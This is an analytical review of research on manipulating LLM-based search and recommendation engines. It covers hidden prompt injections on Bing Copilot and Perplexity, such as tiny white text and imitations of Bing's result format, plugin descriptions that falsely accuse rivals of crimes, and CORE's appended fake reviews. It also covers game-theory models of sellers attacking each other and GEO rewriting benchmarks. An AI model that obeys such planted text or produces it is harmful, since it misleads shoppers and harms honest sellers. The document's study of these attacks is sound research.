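In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) filled 50 pages on their laboratory's website with invented cameras, books and news. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to look up named products, some on that website and some from real brands, and recommend one. Some of the invented pages contained injected instructions, which the team could hide as tiny white text. Several of these imitated the data format in which Bing passes search results to its model, so that the text that followed seemed to come from the system. Others contained only a greeting to Bing and a claim that the camera was the best one to buy.

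With an injected instruction, Bing recommended the invented camera in 59.4% of answers, compared with 34.0% without one. That was about as often as it recommended real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm (57.9%). The published table gives exactly 57.9% for the real cameras both before and after the attack, probably because all the figures come from the same searches. If so, 34.0% is the rate for invented cameras without planted text that appeared alongside the attacker's. The attack may have made Bing recommend those cameras less often, which would make the gain look larger than it was.

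A second test shows that planted text can hurt competing products. When all the candidates were invented cameras, Bing recommended both of two comparable ones every time. After an attack, it recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because it recommended the other less often.

Bing's answer mentioned only the attacker's camera 36% of the time when the planted text echoed the wording of the shopper's request, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise.

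Since the invented pages ranked far too low for an ordinary search to find them, Nestaas and colleagues had to name their website in the query. They accept that real users wouldn't phrase a query this way, but it kept false products out of other people's searches. In one experiment, the engines found the page without this help. The laboratory's main website and its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, both appear in the top five results for its name. The team added a footnote to the GitHub page with an instruction saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory, then asked the engines about the laboratory in general terms. Whenever Perplexity read the page, it repeated the claim: in 8 of 8 answers with its default model, 8 of 8 with GPT-4o and 7 of 7 with Claude 3 Opus. Bing did so in 5 of 5. Few other pages compete for that query, so it was an easy target.

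An attacker can also promote a page without editing it. When the team planted text on one news page in favour of a different, invented newspaper, the attack on Bing worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page that held the text. The attack worked best when the text was on the last page the model read, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues had found that ordinary pages benefit from coming first.

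A page may also reach the model more easily than it reaches human readers. In half of the searches Nestaas and colleagues examined, Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth in Bing's own index, where most people would never see it.

### Choosing between plugins

Nestaas and colleagues ran a similar test on plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call. Developers write a description of each plugin, and the model uses the descriptions to choose. The researchers offered Claude 3 and GPT-4 several news plugins, each tied to one source such as the BBC or CNN, plus a neutral one that combined many sources.

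An attack made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely as its rivals to be chosen by the model, and raised some plugins' selection rates from 0% to over 90%. Calling a plugin the best source of news on the internet made no difference, but accusing all the other developers of serious crimes worked, even without an instruction to prefer the attacker's plugin. A defence that only looks for instructions would miss such a false accusation.

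### Several attackers at once

When one seller gains from planted text, its rivals have a reason to plant text too. Nestaas and colleagues asked the engines to choose among four invented products and varied how many carried injected instructions. The labels on their charts appear to show how much a product's chance of being recommended changed when its seller joined the attackers, so +0.32 would mean a rise of 32 percentage points.

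| Engine | No rival attacking yet | One rival attacking | Two rivals attacking | All three rivals attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.41 | −0.05 |
| Perplexity with Mistral Large | +0.18 | +0.29 | +0.28 | −0.32 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | −0.05 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.99 |

Most engines already recommended nearly everything, so attacking did little to increase the first attacker's own recommendations. It gained an advantage by pushing the others down, which gave each of them a reason to attack too. Once all four attacked, the engines recommended them less often than if none had. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma and say that a seller has reason to attack no matter how many rivals already do.

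The last column shows that, on every engine, the one remaining honest seller lost by joining the other three in attacking. Claude 3 Opus recommended that seller nearly every time while only the other three attacked, and recommended almost nobody once all four did. Still, these figures understate the motive to attack, because a seller would rather be the only recommendation than one of four. When Perplexity recommended a single book, that book's page nearly always contained planted text.

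### The prisoner's dilemma and Hu's repeated game

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models the problem as a game in which two sellers of interchangeable products divide a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market reduced to β, because the answers are worse and shoppers trust them less. If no attack succeeds, they split the full market evenly.

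The payoffs below use illustrative values of p = 0.6, c = 0.05 and β = 0.5. Each cell lists the first seller's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second seller stays honest | Second seller attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller stays honest** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| **First seller attacks** | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.36 |

If the second seller doesn't attack, the first earns 0.75 by attacking instead of 0.50. If the second does attack, the first earns 0.36 by attacking instead of 0.20. The second seller has the same incentive, so both attack and earn 0.36 each, although each would have earned 0.50 if neither had attacked.

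Sellers who meet every week can punish each other, and this may keep them honest. Hu first assumes a harsh rule called grim trigger, under which each seller stays honest until the other attacks and then attacks forever. Write R for the payoff when both are honest (0.50), T for attacking an honest rival (0.75) and Q for mutual attack (0.36). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a unit of profit in the next period is worth today. Permanent honesty is worth R/(1−δ), and attacking now is worth T + δQ/(1−δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

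$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-Q} = \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

With the values above, δ must be at least 0.25/0.39, or 0.64. Under tit-for-tat, a seller answers one attack with one attack and then returns to honesty. This punishment is milder, so sellers must be more patient, with δ at least 1 − 2c/p, or 0.83.

A higher attack cost makes restraint easier to sustain under both grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Heavier damage from mutual attacks also helps, but only under grim trigger, because the tit-for-tat sellers never attack at the same time. If the sellers differ, restraint depends on the one with more to gain from attacking, either because its attacks are more effective or less costly, or because it cares less about the future.

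A better defence can make restraint harder or easier, depending on the cost of an attack. Suppose attacks are free and a search company cuts their success rate from 0.6 to 0.2. The δ required for restraint then rises from 0.77 to 0.91, because the defence also weakens the rival's future attacks, which are the seller's punishment for attacking. If attacks have a fixed cost of 0.05, the same cut lowers the required δ from 0.64 to 0.45, because a weak attack no longer repays its cost.

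Hu also describes "futile defense regions". For example, with δ = 0.6 and the other values unchanged, an attacker's profit is highest at a success rate of two thirds, so limiting attacks to any rate above that changes nothing, and attacking stops being profitable only below one third. This result depends on the odd assumption that when a seller picks a weaker attack, its rival also attacks more weakly. In Hu's formulas for sellers with different success rates, a seller facing a fixed cost always earns more by attacking more strongly, so any limit on success reduces its profit.

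The extension to many sellers contains a mistake. When every seller attacks, its formula gives each one the share that only a successful attacker would receive. With two sellers and the values above, it gives 0.60, whereas the two-seller formula gives 0.36. If failed attacks are counted properly, a lone attacker among ten sellers earns 0.59 instead of an honest share of 0.10, and each seller earns 0.05 if all ten attack. The required δ is then 0.91, so restraint is harder to sustain in a crowded market than between two sellers.

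### Do real sellers fit the model?

Established firms are probably patient enough. A company that discounts profits by 10% a year and can react to rivals within a month has a δ of about 0.99, above every threshold here. A seller who opens a marketplace account, makes sales for a few weeks and disappears has a much lower δ, and by Hu's result the outcome depends on the less patient seller.

Attacks also cost less than Hu assumes. Hu makes a rough estimate by dividing the \$15, \$50 and \$450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent with three model providers by a seller's profit of \$1,000 to \$100,000. Those sums paid for experiments across 50 product categories, so a single seller would spend a small fraction of them, and the instructions that Nestaas and colleagues wrote by hand cost almost nothing. When attacks cost so little, weakening them makes restraint among sellers harder.

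The least realistic assumption is that each seller sees what the other did. Planted text can be invisible to readers or sit on an unrelated page that the answer never mentions. Engines also change their answers from one run to the next, so a seller that slips from first to third place can't tell whether the cause was an attack or chance. Hu acknowledges this and rightly calls full visibility the best case for cooperation, since sellers can't punish an attacker they can't identify.

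The payoffs also depend on the engine. In Hu's analysis, an honest seller gets nothing once a rival's attack succeeds, but Claude 3 Opus favoured the last honest seller. In Paeng's 2026 experiment, an injected instruction lowered a product's chances on Claude Opus 4.6, so a seller facing that model has no reason to attack and there is no dilemma.

The dilemma returns when the model doesn't treat the text as an attack. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) let competing brands optimize their own product descriptions, with Claude, GPT and Gemini as recommenders. The first brand to optimize gained 0.802 on the paper's payoff scale, but each brand gained only 0.007 when all of them did. Not optimizing was worse, as invented brands that didn't optimize received no recommendations in 1,414 trials in which some rivals had. When every brand optimized, the established brand again received the most recommendations,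 with 99% from Claude, 96% from GPT and 85% from Gemini.

### What has changed since 2024

Nestaas and colleagues reported their attacks to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft changed Bing to counter them. Separately, by 11 April 2024, Bing Copilot had raised its limit on how much of each of the team's pages it showed its model, from 400 characters to thousands. OpenAI replaced the plugin store, and Perplexity has since replaced Sonar Large Online with newer models. The team expects nobody can reproduce the exact numbers but believes the general pattern will hold in other systems.

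Nobody appears to have repeated either team's live test on the current products. The closest later work is *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), which uses a similar loop of model-written revisions to attack recommenders that search the web. Martinez's review, which covers work through July 2026, found good evidence that a page can change an engine's answer once the engine has retrieved it. It found no technique whose effect on retrieval was stable over time and across engines.

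The prediction that website owners would start planting text has held up better. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for AI agents that browse the web, includes 32,187 pairs of pages built from injections found on production websites. An attacking program revised those injections after each failure, much as the 2024 tree search did, and the revised versions succeeded 79% of the time on average. These agents were carrying out users' tasks instead of ranking products, but the method still works on models released since. Some models could recognize an injection when asked to look for one but still followed the same injection in the middle of a task.

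## Generative engine optimization and the tests of its gains

Website owners who want to appear in AI answers can also edit their pages openly, making them clearer, better sourced or more impressive. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization, and they published the first large test of it at a data-mining conference in 2024. Martinez notes that marketers often turn the paper's headline figure, a gain in visibility of "up to 40%", into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

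### Nine ways to rewrite a page

The team assembled 10,000 queries from nine sources, including Bing and Google search logs, Oxford essay questions and questions that GPT-4 wrote. About 80% ask for information rather than a product or a particular website. For each query the team took the text of Google's top five results, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote an answer from them, citing a source after every sentence. The team then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. They repeated this for nine rewriting strategies on the 1,000 queries held out for testing.

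Three of the strategies add evidence to the page, as quotations, statistics or citations of outside sources. Five others make the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, or add technical terms or rare words. The ninth is keyword stuffing. The team called its collection GEO-bench, a name that Nimase and colleagues also used in 2026 for a separate comparison of ranking attacks.

### Measuring a page's share of an answer

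A written answer has no list of places from 1 to 10, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed another measure of visibility. Their main one, position-adjusted word count, credits a source with the words of each sentence that cites it and gives early sentences more weight:

$$\mathrm{PAWC}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\; e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite source $c$, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is its position in the answer, and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. A final step scales the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

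Suppose the shoe shop's assistant answers the query about waterproof boots in four sentences with 80 words in total.

| Sentence | Words | Cites | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | the Tarn | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 10 | the Fell | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 20 | the Fell and the Moss | 0.47 | 4.7 each |
| 4 | 30 | the Moss | 0.37 | 11.0 |

The Tarn gets 15.6 weighted words, the Fell 10.8 and the Moss 15.8, so their shares are 37%, 26% and 37%. The Moss supplied half the words of the answer but gets about the same share as the Tarn, which supplied a quarter of them and came first. The team chose this weighting on the assumption that people read the start of an answer more than the end. That is plausible, but the team took it from studies of clicks on ordinary search results and didn't test it on readers of AI answers.

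They also computed a subjective score by having GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven qualities, such as its influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click it. The same model family also wrote the answers.

### Where "up to 40%" comes from

The chosen page had an average share of 19.3% before any edit, close to the 20% that each of five equal pages would get. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding citations to 24.6%. Quotations also raised the subjective score by 28%.

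In a 200-word answer, a gain of 7.9 percentage points is roughly 16 more words. The experiment had no readers, so the 40% gain doesn't measure visits to the page. It also doesn't measure how likely an engine is to find the page, because GPT-3.5 received the page in every trial. The five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so the other four lost whatever the edited page gained.

Keyword stuffing lowered the share to 17.7%. In a second set of averages in the paper's appendix, it matched the unedited page at 19.8%, so at best it didn't help. On Perplexity, keyword stuffing lowered the share from 24.1% to 21.9%, while adding quotations raised it to 29.1%. Martinez points out that the Perplexity test used only 200 examples and that the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

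The rewriting model could also make up evidence, because nothing in the method checked whether the statistics it added were true. In one example, it inserted "a staggering 70%" rise in robots' involvement in work into an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The inserted statistic is new information, although Aggarwal and colleagues present such examples as edits that add no substantial new information. The experiment can't show how much a page would gain from true figures alone.

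The team then rewrote all five pages at once to see what would happen if everyone optimized. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the page ranked first lost 30%. The team concluded that the method could help small publishers compete with large ones. The two percentages probably exaggerate the shift, because the fifth page is likely to have started with a small share of the answer. If the first page held 30% of the answer and the fifth held 8%, the first would lose nine percentage points and the fifth would gain about nine. The result also applies only to small publishers whose pages already rank in Google's top five.

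### Tests with more domains and more competitors

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods more broadly, on question answering and product recommendation, with three domains for each task. It measured how high the model ranked the edited page instead of how many words of the answer were credited to it. Of 54 combinations of method and domain, only 3 showed a significant improvement, and many edits lowered the page's rank. Moving a page nearer the top of the model's context, which is what conventional search engine optimization tries to do, worked much better. The gains from the methods also shrank as more of the competing pages used them.

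Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, found a similar result for product listings. Of the 15 common rewriting heuristics they tried, 10 had no effect or worsened the listing's rank. They did better by optimizing the rewriting model's prompt, revising it based on how the resulting rewrites ranked.

Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) ran 252,000 trials and found that a page's relevance to the query and its position in the model's context were the decisive factors. Martinez also names these as the most reproducible factors in the research, and finds that general writing recipes transfer poorly between settings. A publisher can make a page more relevant, but the retriever and the reranker determine its position, so anyone seeking a prominent citation, by honest or dishonest means, has a reason to care about the reranker.

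The size of the position effect is less certain. *AI Citation Test Finds Source Order Matters Less Than It Looks* (Southern, 2026) reports a controlled test in which order mattered less than the raw data suggested. Search systems try to put the most relevant pages first, so part of the apparent effect of position in raw data can come from relevance.

### Rewriters that learn an engine's preferences

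The nine original recipes were researchers' guesses about what a model would like. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, had language models work out the preferences instead. Their system, AutoGEO, learns its rules in four steps:

1. For each training query, the engine writes an answer from five pages, and a program picks the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most.
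2. A language model explains why the answer used one page more than the other, and a second call condenses the explanation into a short insight.
3. The model merges tens of thousands of these insights in batches, and then merges the results, until one list of candidate rules remains.
4. A last pass removes rules that are vague or spurious.

The surviving rules are mostly sensible writing advice. For research questions, a page should cover every main aspect of the topic and explain causes and mechanisms. For shopping queries, it should give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. A large model then rewrites a page to follow the whole list. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do this rewriting for less than 1% of the cost, rewarding it for visibility, for following the rules and for keeping the page's meaning.

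On the 2023 test queries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers, AutoGEO raised a page's share from 19.4% to 34.9%. The best fixed recipe, improving fluency, reached 23.7%, and the small model reached 27.1%. On a set of research questions, AutoGEO reached 43.8% and the fluency recipe 27.8%. AutoGEO's gains were smaller on other engines, where the share rose from 20.7% to 26.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 19.3% to 22.3% on Claude 3 Haiku.

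AutoGEO also outperformed injected instructions on this engine. Two attacks modelled on those of Nestaas and colleagues raised a page's share of answers to research questions from 20% to about 31%, while AutoGEO raised it to 43.8%. The attacks slightly reduced the completeness and clarity of the answers, whereas AutoGEO's rewrites slightly improved both.

AutoGEO learns what to write from known queries, which a publisher usually doesn't have. Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, infer likely questions from the page itself. Their program extracts the things a page mentions and the relations between them, looks up neighbouring concepts in a knowledge graph, and adds a clause or sentence about relevant ones the page leaves out. Visibility rose by up to 15.9%, again with the set of competing pages fixed in advance. The edits won citations nearly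 twice as often as they lost them.

### Statistics and quotations in a 2026 test

In December 2026, *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that two of the best methods from 2023 had little effect in a lab version of AI search, while targeted fixes had more. The study it covered appears to be *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first posted in March, since the design and results match.

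Tian and colleagues measured whether the engine cites a page at all. They generated 60 queries for each of 204 web pages, used 20 to optimize the page and tested it on the other 40. The engine, GPT-4.1-mini, always received the page as the last of its sources. They also computed the page's share of the answer, so the same nine recipes can be compared across three tests. All figures in the table are percentages.

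| Edit | Share of answer, GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Share of answer, Gemini (Wu and colleagues) | Share of answer, GPT-4.1-mini (Tian and colleagues) | Queries where GPT-4.1-mini cited the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 16.4 | 56.6 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 59.0 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Better fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 60.6 |
| Citations of sources | 24.6 | 21.5 | 16.9 | 60.5 |
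| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 55.8 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 59.1 |
| Rare words | 20.5 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 57.8 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 62.4 |
| AutoGEO | not tested | 34.9 | 17.7 | 68.8 |

Adding statistics or quotations raised the citation rate by at most four points. When the engine first extracted useful passages and then wrote from them, pages with either addition did slightly worse than unedited pages. Simplifying the language, which had middling results in 2023, worked best of the nine recipes in this test. It also beat AutoGEO, which Tian and colleagues call the strongest of the earlier methods. Even keyword stuffing helped a little.

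Their own system, AgentGEO, compares an uncited page with one that the engine cited, diagnoses the problem, makes a specific repair and tries again. It reached a citation rate of 79.5% while changing about 5% of the page, whereas the older methods changed 25%. They also hosted edited pages at public addresses and told ChatGPT's search mode to fetch them, and the citation rate over 160 queries rose from 39% to 48%.

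The diagnoses help explain why the recipes did so little. Tian and colleagues collected 949 pairs of pages that an engine had retrieved for the same query, citing one page and ignoring the other. In 65.5% of the pairs, the ignored page didn't contain the answer to the query. For example, a page on British tax deadlines doesn't answer an American's question about when taxes are due. Another 23.6% failed for technical reasons, such as text that appears only after a script runs. Only 5.4% contained the answer but presented it badly, which a change of style can fix. A language model assigned these labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 100 pairs. Each page was counted only under the first category it failed, so the true share of badly presented pages may be higher.

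Some pages stayed uncited after every repair. For a query about the best online machine learning courses, AgentGEO added course descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page, and the engine still cited Coursera.

### Eighty invented brands on a public website

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, put their test pages on a public shopping site. They invented 80 brands and gave each one six pages with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One page had plain text from a template, and each of the others was rewritten with a different method. The strongest method, CORE, appends text to a page and revises it based on a model's rankings. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six addresses for each brand and told them to open and rank the pages. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same text directly, without web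 access. The table shows each method's average rank among the six.

| Page | ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Grok | Gemini 3.6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Added statistics | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Combined recipes from *C-SEO Bench* | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| E-GEO's optimized rewriter | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| AgenticGEO, which evolves its own strategies | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
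| CORE | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

CORE's page came first for 66% to 76% of brands on the three engines, compared with 17% by chance, and every rewrite beat the plain page on average. Claude, by contrast, put the plain page first most often and ranked CORE's page last on average, much as the larger Claude models marked down planted text in Paeng's earbud test.

These results need some caution because CORE had already received feedback from one of the engines used in the test. Kong and colleagues had fed ChatGPT's rankings of CORE's losing pages back into CORE beforehand. ChatGPT's choices also varied with list order. It chose CORE's page for 94% of brands when the page's address came first in the list and for 74% when it came last.

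The Gemini results are harder to explain. With equal prices and shuffled addresses, Gemini chose CORE's page for 82.5% of brands, but for only 24% and 29% in the two fixed orders. One of those orders put CORE first and the other put it last, so a shuffled order should normally give a result between the two. Something else probably changed between the runs, which makes Gemini's 82.5% a weak basis for any conclusion.

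An average gain also predicted little about a single product. Depending on the pair, two engines agreed on the best page for only 49% to 66% of brands. For a fictional planter for thawing ground, Grok chose the page with added statistics and Gemini chose the CORE page.

A program checked the numbers in each rewritten description against the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics, for unsupported claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", but only 6 of the other 320. The prompt for adding statistics permitted such claims by allowing hypothetical data, and a search company could reasonably call the result spam. When Kong and colleagues moved flagged pages below the others, the pages with added statistics never came first.

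### Why the findings differ

The studies that report the largest gains measured how much of the answer a page supplied. C-SEO Bench and E-GEO measured where the model ranked a page, and Tian and colleagues looked mainly at whether the engine cited it. A page can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. If the shop's assistant already cites the Tarn, a good quotation on the boot's page may add a sentence about it to the answer without changing which boot the assistant recommends first.

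The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Tian and colleagues also computed the share of the answer, which quotations barely changed. AutoGEO increased a page's share by 80% in its own test on Gemini but by only 8% in Tian's, or about 40% when the engine extracted passages first. The two tests used different models, and in the later one a page had to serve 40 new queries instead of one. Even on the original queries, quotations produced a gain of 19% with Gemini, and statistics only 2%. The 2023 gains look real for GPT-3.5 answering one known question from five pages, but a publisher can't expect the same percentages elsewhere.

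Competition also explains some of the gap. The headline 40% gain comes from improving one page while four others stayed the same, and C-SEO Bench shows that the gain shrinks as more competing pages use the same method.

Nearly all of these tests also gave the edited page directly to the model. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that, in production engines, most of the variation in citations arises in retrieval, before the model writes anything. In SAGEO Arena, a simulation of the whole search process, gains at the answer stage could be lost at earlier stages. Edits that supply missing information may fare better than edits of style. When Tian and colleagues made pages compete with 50 others for ten places in BM25's results, the page was both retrieved and cited for 59.8% of queries after AgentGEO's repairs, up from 43.6%.

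### A proposed common standard

In October 2026, Wen and colleagues proposed a standard to make such results easier to compare. Researchers would describe every edit by its layer, action and signal. The layer is the part of the page that changes, such as its wording, information, structure or text addressed to the model. The action is what the editor does, such as inserting, deleting, rephrasing or reordering. The signal is the cue the edit is meant to strengthen, such as evidence, authority or a match with the query. For example, moving a key fact to the top of a page changes the structure (layer) by reordering (action) to make the fact more prominent (signal).

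The scheme has six layers, seven actions and seven signals. When Wen and colleagues mapped published methods onto it, they could confirm only two of the seven actions, inserting and rephrasing, in the original GEO recipes. A benchmark built on those recipes therefore leaves most kinds of editing untested, and the standard would require a leaderboard to report such gaps beside its scores.

A fair comparison of two optimizers would give both the same tasks, permitted edits, feedback and budget. It would report the page's gain in visibility, how well the system still served the user, and how often the edits obeyed the rules. Some of the results above would look different under these conditions. In the test by Tian and colleagues, AutoGEO's rewritten pages scored 18 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, while AgentGEO's scored 82, so evaluators would no longer compare the two directly.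 The statistics recipe could also no longer add invented numbers wherever the rules protect a page's facts.

Wen and colleagues have not tested experimentally whether the standard would improve research. They acknowledge the objections that a fixed list of categories could miss new tactics and that different domains need different tests. In response, they propose keeping each domain's own tasks and revising the categories in numbered versions. Evaluators would also have to state how an edited page reaches the model.

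## Whether an attacked page survives the whole search pipeline

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the edited page directly to the model. In May 2026, Yin and colleagues tested what happens when the page has to reach the model through a search. They ran seven attacks on Amazon product listings, each once with the edited listing held in place and once through a complete search.

### Seven attacks on Amazon listings

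The listings came from a public collection of Amazon searches in which people had graded how well each product matched. Yin and colleagues kept the searches with at least 40 graded products and drew 200 for each of two retrievers, BM25 and a dense one. As in the shoe-shop example, the reranker received ten listings, and the generator received five and recommended three. The open model Qwen3-8B did both the listwise reranking and the recommending.

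The researchers first ran every search on clean listings and chose the ones ranked sixth and tenth as targets. The generator receives only the top five listings, so it could not have recommended either target before the attack.

The frozen-context test kept the edited listing in its original position but still ran the reranker and the generator, so the difference between its results and those of the end-to-end test comes from retrieval and its downstream effects.

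The attacks were an injected instruction that redefines relevance, the tree search from the 2024 work on Perplexity, three kinds of optimized string, and two versions of CORE. The figures below are percentages averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Retriever kept the listing (from 10th) | Recommended from 10th, frozen context | Recommended from 10th, end to end | Recommended from 6th, frozen context | Recommended from 6th, end to end |
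|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reason style | 94.8 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
| CORE, review style | 92.3 | 55.0 | 46.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| Tree search | 88.3 | 56.8 | 40.3 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| Injected instruction | 59.3 | 43.5 | 14.8 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| StealthRank | 76.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 71.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

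Yin and colleagues conclude that frozen-context tests "substantially overstate attack effectiveness". Their results support this for pages that start in tenth place, where the average over the seven attacks falls from 30% in the frozen-context test to 23% end to end. For pages that start in sixth place, the average is 33% in both tests, and both versions of CORE do better end to end. These sixth-place results, which are in the paper's appendix, narrow its main claim to pages that were already close to dropping out of the search.

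### CORE and the repeated query

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, designed CORE for a seller who can send a search to a model and read the ranked answer, but nothing more. It works in a loop:

1. A language model receives the search, the candidate products and the ranking the seller wants. It drafts an argument that would lead a shopper to that ranking.
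2. A program adds the draft to the end of the seller's listing.
3. The target model ranks the candidates again.
4. Another model compares the new ranking with the desired one. If the two are not similar enough, it revises the draft and the loop returns to step 2.

The reason style imitates a model's reasoning about a purchase. It explains the types of product, lists the features that matter, compares brands and ends with the seller's product as the choice. The review style makes the same argument in the past tense, as a buyer's story. In one sample that Yin and colleagues reprint, the buyer tries panini grills from several brands before settling on a favourite. Because the buyer is invented, a shop could treat the text as an ordinary fake review.

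Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 3,000 Amazon products in 15 categories, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 as recommenders. For each product, they took the ten listings that Amazon's search returned and tried to promote the last one. Without CORE, no model ever put that listing in its top five. With the better of CORE's two styles, the listing reached the top five in 91.4% of trials and first place in 80.3%.

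They also optimized a string on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had prompted to imitate the target model. The string did much worse, taking first place in roughly a third of trials. Its perplexity was above 1,000, compared with about 30 for both ordinary listings and the review style.

These are frozen-context results, because the listing always stayed among the ten. Yin and colleagues' rates of 47% and 53.5% are lower, but they come from a much smaller model, which also wrote the text, and they count a place among three recommendations as a success. The difference therefore can't be attributed to the pipeline alone.

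CORE gets through retrieval because its text repeats the shopper's query, and both retrievers score such text higher. Yin and colleagues trace the repetition to the sample answers in CORE's prompts, which lead the writing model to use the query several times. The reason style was the only attack to gain noticeably from going through retrieval when it started in tenth place.

The gain looked larger with the dense retriever, where the success rate was 59%, than with BM25, where it was 48%. But the two samples had only 55 searches in common, and the difference on those would not stay significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

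This strength depends on knowing the search in advance. The Dune's seller could add a fake review about "waterproof boots for wide feet" and do well when a shopper types those words. Other shoppers will ask about rain, bunions or hiking, and the paper doesn't measure how well one text works across a range of searches. Neither retriever had a spam filter, which might have caught the repetition.

### One injected instruction, stage by stage

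The injected instruction lost the most in the pipeline. Under BM25, with the target in tenth place, the 200 searches went as follows.

| Stage | Frozen context | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever returned the listing | 200 | 101 |
| Reranker put it in the top five | 130 | 31 |
| Generator recommended it | 82 | 24 |

End to end, the retriever kept 50.5% of the listings. The reranker put 31 of those 101, or 31%, into the top five, and the generator recommended 24 of those 31, or 77%. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall result:

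$$0.505 \times 0.307 \times 0.774 = 0.12$$

The generator recommended 77% of the 31 listings that reached it, compared with 63% in the frozen-context test, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

Retrieval caused most of the loss. If the generator had recommended the 101 surviving listings at the same rate as in the frozen-context test, about 41 would have been recommended. Retrieval therefore accounts for about 41 of the 58 lost recommendations, and the later stages for the other 17. The attack did better with the dense retriever, which kept 136 of 200 listings. Of these, 51 reached the generator and 35 were recommended.

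Martinez recommends reporting retrieval and citation separately because a high chance of citation after retrieval doesn't make up for a low chance of retrieval.

The instruction fails at retrieval because its text is the same for every search. It lengthens the listing without adding any of the shopper's words, which lowers the listing's BM25 score. A seller could probably fix this easily by putting the query into the instruction, much as CORE does, but Yin and colleagues didn't try it. Their 12% therefore applies only to this text, and a better-adapted instruction might do considerably better.

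### Opposite position preferences

The reranker's part in the loss is harder to explain. It promoted 65% of the listings in the frozen-context test but only 31% of those that survived retrieval. A listing's position in the reranker's prompt probably explains some of the drop.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of position by swapping the attacked listing between sixth and tenth place and leaving the other eight listings alone. They gave the same ten listings to the reranker and, separately, straight to the generator. These are the results, in percentages, for listings that started in tenth place.

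| Attack | Reranker's top three, listing 6th | Reranker's top three, listing 10th | Generator alone recommends, listing 6th | Generator alone recommends, listing 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 31.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| CORE, review style | 43.5 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 30.2 |
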